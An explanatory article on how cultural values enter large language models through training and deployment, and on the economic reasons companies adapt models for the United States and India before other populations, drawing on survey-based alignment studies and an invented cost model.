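# Which populations get value-aligned AI first, and the economic incentives behind the order

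## How values get into a model and what it costs to serve a population

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then produce new text. They run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which people around the world use for writing and advice. Much of that advice concerns questions with no answer that holds everywhere, such as how far to obey a parent or what to tell someone in mourning. A model's replies to such questions favor some answers over others, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

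Only a few countries have developers able to build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time. The same few models therefore serve populations with different values, and companies and governments spend much more on adapting them for some populations than for others. Which populations get a well-adapted model first depends on the stage of development at which a model acquires its values and how much it costs to change them for another population.

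### What alignment with a population means

Alignment with a population is how closely a model's judgements and conduct match what the people of a country or community value, including where they disagree among themselves. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives a testable version, in which the model's responses across a wide range of culturally sensitive situations should match the distribution of judgements in the community. If 70% of a community would tell a son to take over his parents' shop and 30% would tell him to leave, a model that always recommends the shop fails this test because it never gives the minority's answer.

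Fluency, cultural knowledge and refusal of harmful requests can each be mistaken for value alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a message that helps show the differences: "I'm struggling with a loss". If a woman in northern India types it in Hindi, a model that replies in natural Hindi is fluent, and one that takes account of the mourning rites her family is likely to observe shows cultural knowledge. Whether the model then offers her the comfort of faith or a secular reminder that healing takes time is a matter of values, and alignment depends on how people in her community would judge those two replies. If she goes on to ask how to poison the driver who killed her brother and the model declines, it is refusing a harmful request, which a model can do everywhere and still give her the wrong kind of comfort.

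In practice, a model can have some of these properties without the others. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) cites an Arabic-language model that wrote competent Arabic but linked prayer with drinking alcohol. The paper tests knowledge of practices, such as whether a dinner guest in India may eat with her left hand, separately from values. For values it uses opinion surveys, chiefly the World Values Survey, which has more than 600 questions, is run in about 120 countries every five years, and is the usual yardstick for comparing models with populations. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) used the same survey to test Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's models. Alignment improved as the models became more capable in Portuguese, but the pattern was inconsistent in other languages.

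The survey is still an imprecise measure of values. Yao and colleagues found that a person's answers to an abstract questionnaire only weakly predict which value they will put first in a concrete situation, and that their priorities can reverse between topics. National averages also hide disagreement within a country. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked people in five countries about cases such as whether to correct a coworker in public where local custom favours indirect feedback, and agreement was lowest when participants judged their own country. Models could match the majority's choice, but their answers tracked the spread of human opinion poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.24.

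### Pretraining

Values first enter a model during pretraining, the largest stage of training, when it learns from a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The developer pays once, for all populations together, to collect the text and run the computation. What each population gets from pretraining depends on how much it has already written online. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) points out that web scraping leaves out people with little or no internet access, about 37% of humanity by the figure it cites. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it, so somebody has to record or digitise material before a developer can add more.

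Later training does not wipe out what pretraining left behind, and the arithmetic of the usual method shows why. After pretraining, developers often tune a model with a reward model, a second model that scores replies by how much human raters would like them. The tuned model approximates

P_new(y) ∝ P_base(y) × exp(β × r(y))

where P_base(y) is the probability that the pretrained model produces reply y, r(y) is the reward model's score for it, and β sets how strongly the scores count. The scores multiply the old probabilities. A reply that the pretrained model almost never gives stays rare unless its score is very high.

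The scores are also biased by pretraining, because developers build reward models from pretrained models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models, some built on Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. Both families have open weights, which means that the developer has published the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to "Love" and a Llama-based one to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human judgements. The researchers traced the difference to the pretrained models and found that it persisted when they trained their own reward models. They measured preferences for words, so the result does not show which country either model resembles. *Alignment Pretraining*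 (2026), which studied text about AI rather than about national values, also found that differences from pretraining persisted after four model variants went through identical later training with over two million conversations.

### Example answers and raters

Post-training is the later training that shapes a model's conduct, and it usually begins with example answers for the model to imitate. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same small Llama model separately on two popular sets of examples and tracked its replies about immigration. With WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral reply rose by 0.38. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, that probability barely changed, while the probability of a reply supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Much of the WildChat shift came in the first tenth of training.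 Both collections are general-purpose, so a developer who picks one for its quality or price also influences the opinions the model expresses.

Raters then compare several model answers and mark the better one, and their choices become the preference data for the next round of training. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data rarely changes the values a model learned from example answers, because the preferred and rejected answers usually express the same values. When they built pairs that differed in values, training did shift the model. Values can still change at this stage. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed an open model whose safety-related values rose during imitation training and fell again during preference training.

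The case of the woman in mourning shows a problem with ordinary preference data. If the model offers raters four versions of the secular reply, no rater can choose the religious one, and the data will not record how many people wanted it. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens across 21 models. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers to everyday prompts included at least one that leaned towards religion and tradition. Instructing the models to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. So the models could produce the missing answers, but their default values kept those answers out of the data. Default values are the values a model shows when nobody has told it which country or group the user belongs to.

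Better candidate answers are cheap to produce, but developers still have to recruit people to judge them. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, paid for professional translation and surveyed 15,000 people in five countries before collecting 233,319 comparisons for training. Yao and colleagues, a team from Microsoft and several universities, recruited more than 150 people for each of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They screened for nationality, ethnicity, residence, language and family background, and spread the sample across regions in China and ethnic groups in Singapore. Participants worked only on questions that they rated as important, distinctive and realistic for their own culture. They also stated which values came first, because a plain rating mixes agreement with fluency and helpfulness. The software that filters questions can be reused for a fifth country, but that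 country would need its own participants and judgements, because the estimates shifted when the researchers substituted one culture's answers for another's or used only some subgroups.

The fixed cost of alignment is the cost of gathering data, hiring raters and testing for one population, however many users it has. It hardly depends on the size of the country. In a simple random sample, the margin of error depends on how many people answer (roughly 8 percentage points for 150 people) and hardly at all on the size of the population. Singapore has about six million inhabitants and China about 1.4 billion, so if a sample of 150 people costs the same in both countries, it costs over two hundred times as much per inhabitant in Singapore.

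Developers have often saved money by hiring whoever was available. Mihalcea and colleagues cite a 2018 count in which 75% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were in the United States and 16% were in India. That figure is old and covers only one platform, but small imbalances can grow in training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training sets that mixed the typical answers of one American group, such as Democrats, with those of a contrasting group, varying the first group's share from 0% to 100%. On the questions covered in training, all five training sequences they tried moved the models further towards the larger group than its share of the data would suggest. A fresh round of training on balanced example answers easily corrected this bias. A common form of preference training corrected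 it only when a clear majority of the answers came from the neglected group, and some other sequences never restored an even balance. Smaller models that learned from the biased one also picked up its bias, even when their training material contained no opinion questions.

A population whose data is added late may therefore need more of it than one whose data was included from the start. However, the experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions about American opinion, and the need for extra data largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, as current frontier models generally do.

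### Written rules and instructions at deployment

Companies also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public rulebook that the company trains its models to follow. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for Claude and state that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The developer pays for the drafting once and applies the result everywhere, so a new population adds almost nothing to the cost but also gets no rules of its own.

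OpenAI is uneasy about how much moral authority this gives it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if models obeyed or refused according to OpenAI's own view of the social good, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a rulebook that puts human safety and human rights above everything else is already a moral position, and it binds users in every country.

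Values enter last through the instructions that an operator, such as a school or a ministry, adds when it puts a model to use. These are usually written as a system message, which is text the model receives before the user's words. This is the cheapest form of localisation, the adaptation of one global model to a country's language, law, curriculum or norms. The operator generally pays, and each population needs its own instructions and tests. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes governments that ask for localised versions and mentions a pilot for students in Estonia. Under the limits it sets, localisation may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and where the law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, the reply must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

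Instructions are less effective than their price might suggest. Yao and colleagues found that naming a culture in the prompt brought models' answers closer to those of its people, but the simulated answers still covered too narrow a range and reflected some subgroups more than others. Agarwal and colleagues got negligible gains from prompting for India. A government that wants more control can fund a sovereign model, which is developed mainly by domestic institutions, often with public money, and presented as a national alternative to foreign models. The government then either pays for the earlier stages as well or starts from someone else's open weights and inherits the values in them.

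### Why fixed costs favour large groups

In *Preference Externalities* (1999), the economist Joel Waldfogel worked out the consequences of costs like these. He asks whether a person who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota, will find any. A restaurant has costs to cover however few people eat there, so the answer depends on how many others in Fargo want Afghan food too. Consumers with the same tastes help one another by bringing a product into existence, an effect Waldfogel calls a preference externality.

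Consumers with different tastes may not benefit one another, and may even harm one another. Waldfogel gives the example of a town where a fruit seller needs ten customers to survive. Five residents eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so an apple seller gets all ten and stays in business. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana seller can now attract them and the five who prefer bananas. The apple seller is left with five customers and closes, and the residents who eat only apples get nothing, even though nobody has discriminated against them. If a seller needed only one customer to survive, both fruits would be on sale.

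Waldfogel then studied 246 American radio markets, where Black and white listeners had sharply different tastes. Stations in formats with a mostly Black audience drew 61% of Black listening and about 3% of white listening. An additional million Black residents was associated with roughly seven more of these stations and a rise of about three percentage points in the share of Black residents listening. An additional million white residents had no significant effect on Black listening.

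Newspapers are a closer parallel to AI. A typical American city had many radio stations but one major daily paper, whose publisher had to choose which readers to target. Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine, describes Waldfogel's finding that Black residents were less likely to subscribe in cities with larger white populations. *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* concludes more generally that, with fixed costs, only products that a substantial group wants reach the market, and that groups with different preferences can hurt each other as a result. A single global model with one set of default values is more like the daily paper than like radio. As with the fruit town, a domestic chatbot may depend on bilingual customers who would settle for it, and if they leave for a stronger foreign model, people who speak only the local language can lose the product that suited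 them.

Waldfogel accepts that thin supply to a small group can be efficient, because more variety may benefit the group less than it costs. He also expected larger markets to help, since a satellite or internet station can reach scattered listeners who are too few in any one place to support a local station. Likewise, the relevant group for a chatbot is everyone who shares the preference, wherever they live. Cheaper customisation reduces the group size needed to support a product, and so does public money. Waldfogel observes that bookshops open in rich and populous places, while governments put libraries in less populous ones too.

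### A simple cost model

The argument fits into one inequality, which is this reference's own illustration and not a published result. A company has a reason to serve a population when

N × m × d + S > F

N is the number of users, and m is the company's yearly margin on each. The term d is the share of that margin the company would lose if the model's values suited these users badly. S is outside money or strategic benefit, such as a government contract, and F is the fixed cost of alignment. All the numbers below are invented. F is $3 million and d is 2% throughout.

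| Users (N) | Margin per user (m) | N × m × d | Outside support needed (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $20 | $4 million | none |
| 100 million | $0.50 | $1 million | more than $2 million |
| 1 million | $20 | $0.4 million | more than $2.6 million |

The company serves the 10 million users without outside funding. It doesn't serve the population of 100 million because each person brings in too little revenue. The population of one million spends as much per person as the 10 million do, but it gets an aligned model only if its government or another funder adds more than $2.6 million.

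Disagreement within a population can make it unprofitable to serve. Suppose the 10 million users split into two equal camps that want opposite things, and each camp needs its own $3 million of work. Each camp is worth only $2 million, so neither gets the work. The 100 million users, by contrast, become profitable to serve if F is a one-off payment and the company will wait four years for its money. They then bring in $4 million, enough to cover F, although part of F is likely to recur with each new model that needs testing.

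The hardest term to observe from outside is d. With no outside money, the company breaks even when d equals F divided by N × m, which is 1.5% for the 10 million users, 6% for the 100 million and 15% for the one million. A good local rival raises d because dissatisfied users can switch to it. A law that shuts non-compliant models out of a country can push d close to 100%. But many people use a chatbot for help with code or homework and will put up with advice that sounds foreign. If they stay whatever the model's values are, d is near zero, so N × m × d is near zero however many of them there are, and the company has no market incentive to align the model with them.

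## The United States and the default values of frontier models

The United States got models that reflect many of its values without anyone paying for that separately. To build a general product, companies bought text, hired staff and looked for customers, and much of what they found was American. In the cost model, F was close to zero for the home market, where revenue was also highest. The default values of frontier models don't exactly match the average American's, though. They are also close to those of Canada and parts of northern Europe, and in Europe they suit educated and secular people best.

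### Why the home market needed no budget of its own

English dominates the web, where developers get most of their pretraining text. W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it could identify on 30 June 2026, compared with 6.1% for Spanish and 6.0% for German. These site counts are rough because OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each. Many developers also train on Common Crawl, a public web archive. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* counts 122 language codes that each cover under 0.1% of pages in a 2026 edition of that archive.

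People in Lagos and Delhi also write in English, and a text's language doesn't determine the values in it. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on English material with Japanese moral norms outperformed one trained on Japanese material with Western norms. The share of English in a model's training data therefore only roughly indicates how much American opinion the model picks up.

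Post-training adds a second American influence. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have their headquarters in California. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, the seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while an independent trust elects a majority of the board. The people who run or oversee one American company therefore make the final decisions about Claude's written rules. Most workers on Mechanical Turk were also American in 2018, though frontier developers may recruit raters quite differently today.

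Post-training may also affect the models' politics. Czolgowski and Iyasele report Rozado's finding that most conversational models, including GPT-4, leaned left on political tests, while models that had only been pretrained were comparatively neutral. Web text alone would not explain that difference.

The paying customers are largely American too. Americans accounted for 64% of consumer spending on AI apps from early 2023 to January 2025, according to Appfigures' *The US is the Most Lucrative Market for AI Apps* (2025). Britain came second with 6%. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT dominates mobile AI market* puts the American share of revenue from ChatGPT's mobile app at 38%, while India led in downloads with 13.7%. Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported from Anthropic's listing documents that about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. *Anthropic's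 IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts total revenue for that year at $4.585 billion, so American customers paid roughly $3 billion.

Revenue by country is an imperfect guide to whose values a company has reason to care about. According to Eastmoney, Anthropic made about 47% of its 2025 sales through partners such as Amazon and Google, and subscriptions brought in less than 20% of revenue. An American firm that buys access to Claude may use it to answer customers in Brazil. Usage is also spreading faster than these figures suggest. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes an increasingly global user base. Still, a company that watches its income will notice dissatisfaction among American customers first.

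### From a survey question to a similarity score

Researchers usually find out which countries a model resembles by asking it survey questions and comparing its answers with those of real respondents. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, did this for eight models and the 66 countries and regions in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. They kept 144 of the survey's 259 questions. The questions they dropped included some about the respondent's last twelve months, which a model cannot have lived through, and a quiz question about the United Nations Security Council.

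More than 1,000 people had answered the survey in each country, and the share choosing each option gives the country's answer distribution. To get the model's distribution, the researchers showed it the question in English, with five examples of the required format, and asked it for a percentage for each option. The basic prompt named no country and told the model to use its "understanding of how humans may respond", so its answers estimate how people in general would respond, which may differ from the advice it would give.

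The last step is to compare the two distributions. Suppose a survey asks how important religion is in people's lives and offers four answers. The figures in this example are invented.

| Answer | Country | Model | Country, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Rather important | 30% | 30% | 70% | 90% | 20 |
| Not very important | 20% | 10% | 90% | 100% | 10 |
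| Not at all important | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 50 percentage points, or 0.5. This is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It treats "very" and "rather important" as closer together than "very" and "not at all", which a simple count of mismatches would not. On a scale with k answers the largest possible distance is k − 1, so

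similarity = 1 − distance / (k − 1) = 1 − 0.5/3 ≈ 0.83

The researchers then average this score over all the questions.

A score of 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with no information about the country that gave each answer 25% would also score 0.83 here. An uninformative answer can score even lower, as Czolgowski and Iyasele show with Bielik, a Polish model. They had it answer as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education and rate how important God was in his life from 1 to 10. In the survey, 37% of such men chose 10, but 90% of Bielik's replies were 5, and the similarity was only about 0.64.

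Some countries are also closer to the world average than others, so a model that gives average answers will score well with them even if it has learned nothing specific about them. Liu, Kaneko and Chu therefore also calculated how well the average human distribution matched each country. They call a model appropriately aligned with a country if its score is about the same as this benchmark, over-aligned if it is higher, and under-aligned if it is lower.

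### Which countries the models resemble

GPT-5 had the highest average similarity across all countries in Liu, Kaneko and Chu's comparison, at 0.862. The most detailed results are for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. On a question with four answers, the gap between the United States and Egypt is about a third of the distance between adjacent answers. That is modest for any one question, but it is an average over 144 questions.

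Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia had high raw scores, but DeepSeek-R1 matched them less well than the human-average benchmark did. The model was appropriately aligned with the United States, over-aligned with Canada and some other developed countries, and under-aligned with most of the rest, including Mexico and Libya. Three of the eight models, including GPT-3.5, did not beat the benchmark for any country. The other five beat it for only a few, such as the United States and Canada.

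DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model, but its pattern resembles GPT-4's more than it should if the developer's location decided a model's values. Liu, Kaneko and Chu suspect the cause is similar training text, which would fit the high similarity they found between the models' own answers. But the amount of text in a country's language can't be the whole explanation either, because the models score higher with Mongolia and Slovakia than with China, even though there is far less text in Mongolian or Slovak than in Chinese.

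Tao and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a Western leaning in OpenAI's models. They asked several GPT models ten questions about values and placed the answers on a map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, the other from concern with survival to self-expression. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's summary, all five models landed near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that this method compared single answers with survey data, so it gave each model one position on the map and could not show whether the model reflected disagreement within a country.

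Newer models still lean the same way, at least on personal matters. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, a 2026 audit, examined advice instead of survey answers. It gave Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini ten personal dilemmas, covering ten countries and seven languages, and scored 840 replies against the World Values Survey. The replies were on average 0.76 points more individualist than people's answers to the survey. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85, followed by India, at 0.82. Claude and GPT-5.4 were almost equally biased, and Gemini was somewhat less so.

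Japan was the only country where the models erred in the opposite direction, by 0.43 points. Their advice fitted an old stereotype of Japanese conformity better than it fitted what Japanese people now tell pollsters. So a model can overstate as well as understate how much a population's values differ from American ones, and outdated cultural knowledge may even do harm.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten model configurations with 50,116 people interviewed for the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024, in 29 European countries and Israel. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They matched people best in Scandinavian and central European countries and worst in some Balkan and Baltic countries. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, the two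 extremes, was 0.09, or about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The survey doesn't cover the United States, but the results suggest that "American" is too narrow a name for the models' defaults.

### What survey answers can miss

All these scores depend on the assumption that a model's answers to a questionnaire show how it will behave with users. Wightman and colleagues call multiple-choice answers an imperfect substitute for values and cite criticism that such answers don't represent how models naturally behave. Liu, Kaneko and Chu's method has a further weakness. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that models could often state a group's spread of opinion accurately but failed to reproduce it when giving one reply at a time, as they do with chatbot users.

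The audit of personal dilemmas comes closer to real use. The individualist bias grew when the dilemma concerned marriage or gender roles, and it reversed when the question was whether to defer to authority at work. An average can hide these differences, so a model could get a respectable overall score for a country while giving its people poor advice on both kinds of dilemma.

Refusals distort the comparison as well. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8% of the European survey prompts, against 0.8% for Mistral's large model. Wightman and colleagues limited their main comparison to questions that every model had answered, which excluded eight, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions. People are most likely to notice which side a chatbot favors on those topics. The models were also inconsistent. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer in all 20 attempts on only 15% of the questions, so the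 researchers had to treat its most frequent answer as its view.

Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score in that study, at 0.745, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale. An answer of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 is never more than five points from anyone else's answer, so this tendency may account for part of the score. The study checked whether such habits could explain the differences between groups and concluded that they did not explain the main findings.

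The World Values Survey also has problems as a test of models' values. Interviewers collected its latest wave between 2017 and 2022, partly during the pandemic, and researchers still use it. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) used it to test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched this wave better than the two before it. A model that reflects changes in opinion since 2022 could therefore score lower because it is more current. The survey's questions and published results were probably also in the models' training data, so a good score may partly reflect memorization.

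It is also unclear how well the survey's questions work in different countries. Wightman and colleagues cite research by Alemán and Woods, who warn that the survey's value scales don't support meaningful comparison outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If they are right, Egypt's low score could come partly from the questionnaire. The countries with the least reliable measurements are often the ones where the models appear to do worst.

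The leaning towards rich Western countries appears real despite these caveats. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu shuffled the answer options or changed the examples in the prompt, each model's scores across countries hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.96. The European study, which used newer data from a different survey, and the audit of dilemmas, which looked at advice, both found a related pattern. The direction of the bias is much better established than its size, and a difference of one or two hundredths between two countries means very little.

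### Differences within countries

Wightman and colleagues scored how closely each respondent agreed with the models, to compare people within a country. Europeans with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs agreed more. People who found it easiest to live on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest.

Scores differed more by religion than by any other factor except country. Muslims scored 0.035 below the average, the largest shortfall of any social group in the study, and Protestants scored 0.051 above Muslims. More religious people generally scored lower than less religious ones. Conservative views on topics such as gay rights may explain much of the gap. The study included several questions on gay rights, and most models either refused to answer them or answered in favour of equality. Men's and women's scores differed by less than 0.01.

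Sweden scores higher than Bulgaria and has more graduates and fewer religious people, but such demographic differences explain little of the spread in scores between countries. When the researchers reweighted respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of age, education, religion and other characteristics, the countries' scores moved only slightly closer together. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation between countries fell from 0.032 to 0.029, and for most other models it fell by less.

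Country and social position therefore both matter. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, which was at least as much as all 15 social characteristics combined. Together, country and social characteristics explained 28% to 43%. More than half of the variation was among people who share a country and a social profile.

The result also depends on what counts as a value. For most models, country explained much less on the 21 questions about abstract personal priorities than on the full set, which included climate policy, trust and European unification. Two people may care equally about fairness and still disagree about whether the government should reduce differences in income. A developer who wants to serve "Bulgarian values" would have to decide which kind of value to match, and each choice would give a different list of neglected groups.

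Wightman and colleagues' figures can't be generalized to Americans, but the US market is clearly divided too. In the World Values Survey, 39% of Americans give God the highest possible importance in their lives, while the GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested fell on the secular side of the map. The models that Rozado found to be left-leaning would suit one half of American politics better than the other. The Americans whose values these models neglect are numerous, aren't poor, and speak the language in which the models work best. They still lack a default that matches their values because a single set of defaults can't match both sides of a disagreement, however much revenue each side brings in.

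## India: many users, little revenue

Indians download more AI apps than people in any other country but spend very little on them. OpenAI chose India for the first in a planned series of tests of models' knowledge of particular cultures, and Anthropic gathered better training data in ten Indian languages. India accounted for only about 1% of spending in AI apps at the time, so under the cost model its population should have had to wait for an adapted model.

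### Downloads and spending

Most figures on Indian AI use come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app downloads and sales. India accounted for roughly 20% of the world's generative AI app downloads in 2025 and about 1% of in-app spending, according to poweredbyai.app's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch report. A download elsewhere therefore earned about 25 times as much as one in India. Another Sensor Tower report, covered in Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026), put India at 16% of 3.8 billion downloads and less than 1% of revenue. On those figures, a download elsewhere earned about 19 times as much.

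Many people who install the apps go on to use them. India had about 19% of the users of leading AI assistant apps in 2025, compared with 10% for the United States. In January 2026 ChatGPT had 180 million monthly users in India and Google's Gemini had 118 million. The average American user spent about 21% more time on the apps each week than the average Indian user. By November 2026 India had become ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users, according to Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) adds that the Indian audience had doubled since January, though Singh did not say how many users there were or how many paid.

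Indians spend little on other apps too. TechCrunch's *India’s app market is booming* gives revenue of about $0.03 per download across Indian apps, compared with more than $0.20 in Southeast Asia and Latin America. All these numbers cover only in-app purchases. AI companies also sell contracts to businesses and subscriptions on their websites, so they earn more in India than the 1% suggests.

### What IndQA tests

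OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (November 2025) describes a test of Indian culture with 2,278 questions in 12 languages, on ten subjects that include food, sport, law and religion. OpenAI had 261 Indian experts, including a Telugu screenwriter, an editor of Kannada dictionaries and a chess grandmaster, write the questions directly in each language instead of translating them from English. One of the languages is Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use in conversation.

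For each question, an expert also wrote an ideal answer and a rubric listing what a good answer should include or avoid, with a set number of points for each item. A second AI model checks the reply against the rubric. For example, if a question about a wedding custom has three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, a reply that meets the first and third scores 7 out of 10. This scoring method lets the test use open questions that need some reasoning, whereas older multilingual tests mostly relied on translation or multiple choice.

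OpenAI then made the test harder. It tried every question on its strongest models of the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of them failed. This leaves room to measure progress, but it also means that a low score doesn't show that a model fails most Indian users. The filter may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against rivals, because it selected questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. The questions differ between languages, so a higher score in Tamil than in Punjabi doesn't show that a model is better at Tamil. OpenAI plans to use IndQA mainly to track its own models over time, and it reported large gains over the previous couple of years with substantial room left to improve.

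IndQA mostly measures cultural knowledge and reasoning. It could test whether a model can describe the rites of the woman in mourning, but not which kind of comfort her community would prefer. Some questions on ethics or religion probably involve values, but each has a single ideal answer, so a model can get full marks without reflecting any disagreement among Indians. The experts are journalists, scholars and artists, and the test can't show how closely their judgements match those of farmers or shopkeepers.

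AI models still lean toward foreign values. The 2026 audit of advice on personal dilemmas, which included GPT-5.4, a newer model than those OpenAI used to filter IndQA, found the advice for Indians too individualist.

OpenAI said it started with India because about a billion Indians don't use English as their main language, the country has 22 official languages, and it was ChatGPT's second-largest market. "Market" here must mean users, since Britain came second in spending. OpenAI therefore considered a large number of users enough to justify the work before they brought in much money.

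IndQA was also a small project for an AI company, with an average of about 190 questions and 22 experts per language. If a test like this cost $1 million, an invented figure, it would cost about one cent for each of the 100 million people in India who used ChatGPT weekly in early 2026. Changing how a model behaves costs more than testing it, but India's many users would keep the cost per user down there too.

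### Anthropic's work in ten languages

When Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru, it said it had begun a company-wide effort six months earlier to select better and more representative training data in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Punjabi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. It reported that its models had improved and that it was still working on their fluency, but it included no scores in the announcement.

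Anthropic is also building tests with Karya, an Indian organization that pays people to produce language data, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help steer AI. The tests cover practical tasks in areas such as farming and law. Experts from two Indian nonprofits contribute: Digital Green, which advises farmers, and Adalat AI, which works with courts. Anthropic plans to publish the tests so other developers can use them.

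Tests like these should show whether Claude can give a correct answer in clear Marathi to a farmer who asks about a crop disease. Marathi speakers are unlikely to disagree much about what a good answer to that question is, but they may well disagree about whether the farmer's daughter should choose her own husband. Better Marathi alone won't make Claude's advice on that reflect the range of their views. Between them, the two companies have paid for fluency, cultural knowledge and practical competence, all of which are easier to measure than values.

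### Which languages the companies left out

Nine Indian languages appear on both lists. OpenAI's list also includes Odia, and Anthropic's includes Urdu. That leaves 11 of India's 22 official languages on neither list. The table compares some of the 22, using rounded counts of native speakers from India's 2011 census.

| Language | In OpenAI's IndQA | In Anthropic's data work | Native speakers, 2011 |
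|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | yes | yes | 528 million |
| Bengali | yes | yes | 97 million |
| Urdu | no | yes | 51 million |
| Odia | yes | no | 38 million |
| Malayalam | yes | yes | 35 million |
| Punjabi | yes | yes | 33 million |
| Assamese | no | no | 15 million |
| Maithili | no | no | 14 million |
| Santali | no | no | 7 million |
| Konkani | no | no | 2 million |

The 11 languages on at least one list are the 11 official languages with the most native speakers. The census is old, but Punjabi, in eleventh place, has far more native speakers than Assamese, in twelfth, so newer figures are unlikely to change the top 11.

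Income is harder to connect to the companies' choice of languages. Anthropic included Malayalam and left out Odia, which has slightly more speakers but is the language of a much poorer state. But OpenAI included Odia and left out Urdu, which has more speakers than either. Neither company included Konkani, the language of Goa, one of India's richest states, apparently because it has only two million speakers.

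Official status may matter too. About 50 million people told the census they spoke Bhojpuri, more than the number who speak Malayalam or Punjabi, but neither company includes it on its list. The census counts Bhojpuri under Hindi, the constitution doesn't list it as a separate language, and most of its speakers live in poor parts of northern India. With so few cases, there is no way to tell whether poverty, official status or a shortage of written text is the main reason they left it out.

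The models may have learned some of a language that isn't on these lists, such as Assamese, from the web. But its speakers can't count on anyone having checked how well the models use it.

### Why companies invest before the revenue arrives

Expected growth is the simplest explanation for why AI companies pursue Indian users who bring in little revenue. India has more than a billion internet users and around 700 million smartphone owners. In Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push*, the analyst Mohammad Faisal A suggests that 10% or 20% of India's digital users might eventually subscribe. He describes this as hundreds of millions of people, though 10% is closer to 100 million. At just under $5 a month, roughly the price of OpenAI's cheaper ChatGPT Go plan, 100 million subscribers would bring in almost $6 billion a year. Current spending doesn't show that so many people will pay, but a company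 that thinks they might has a reason to win them over early.

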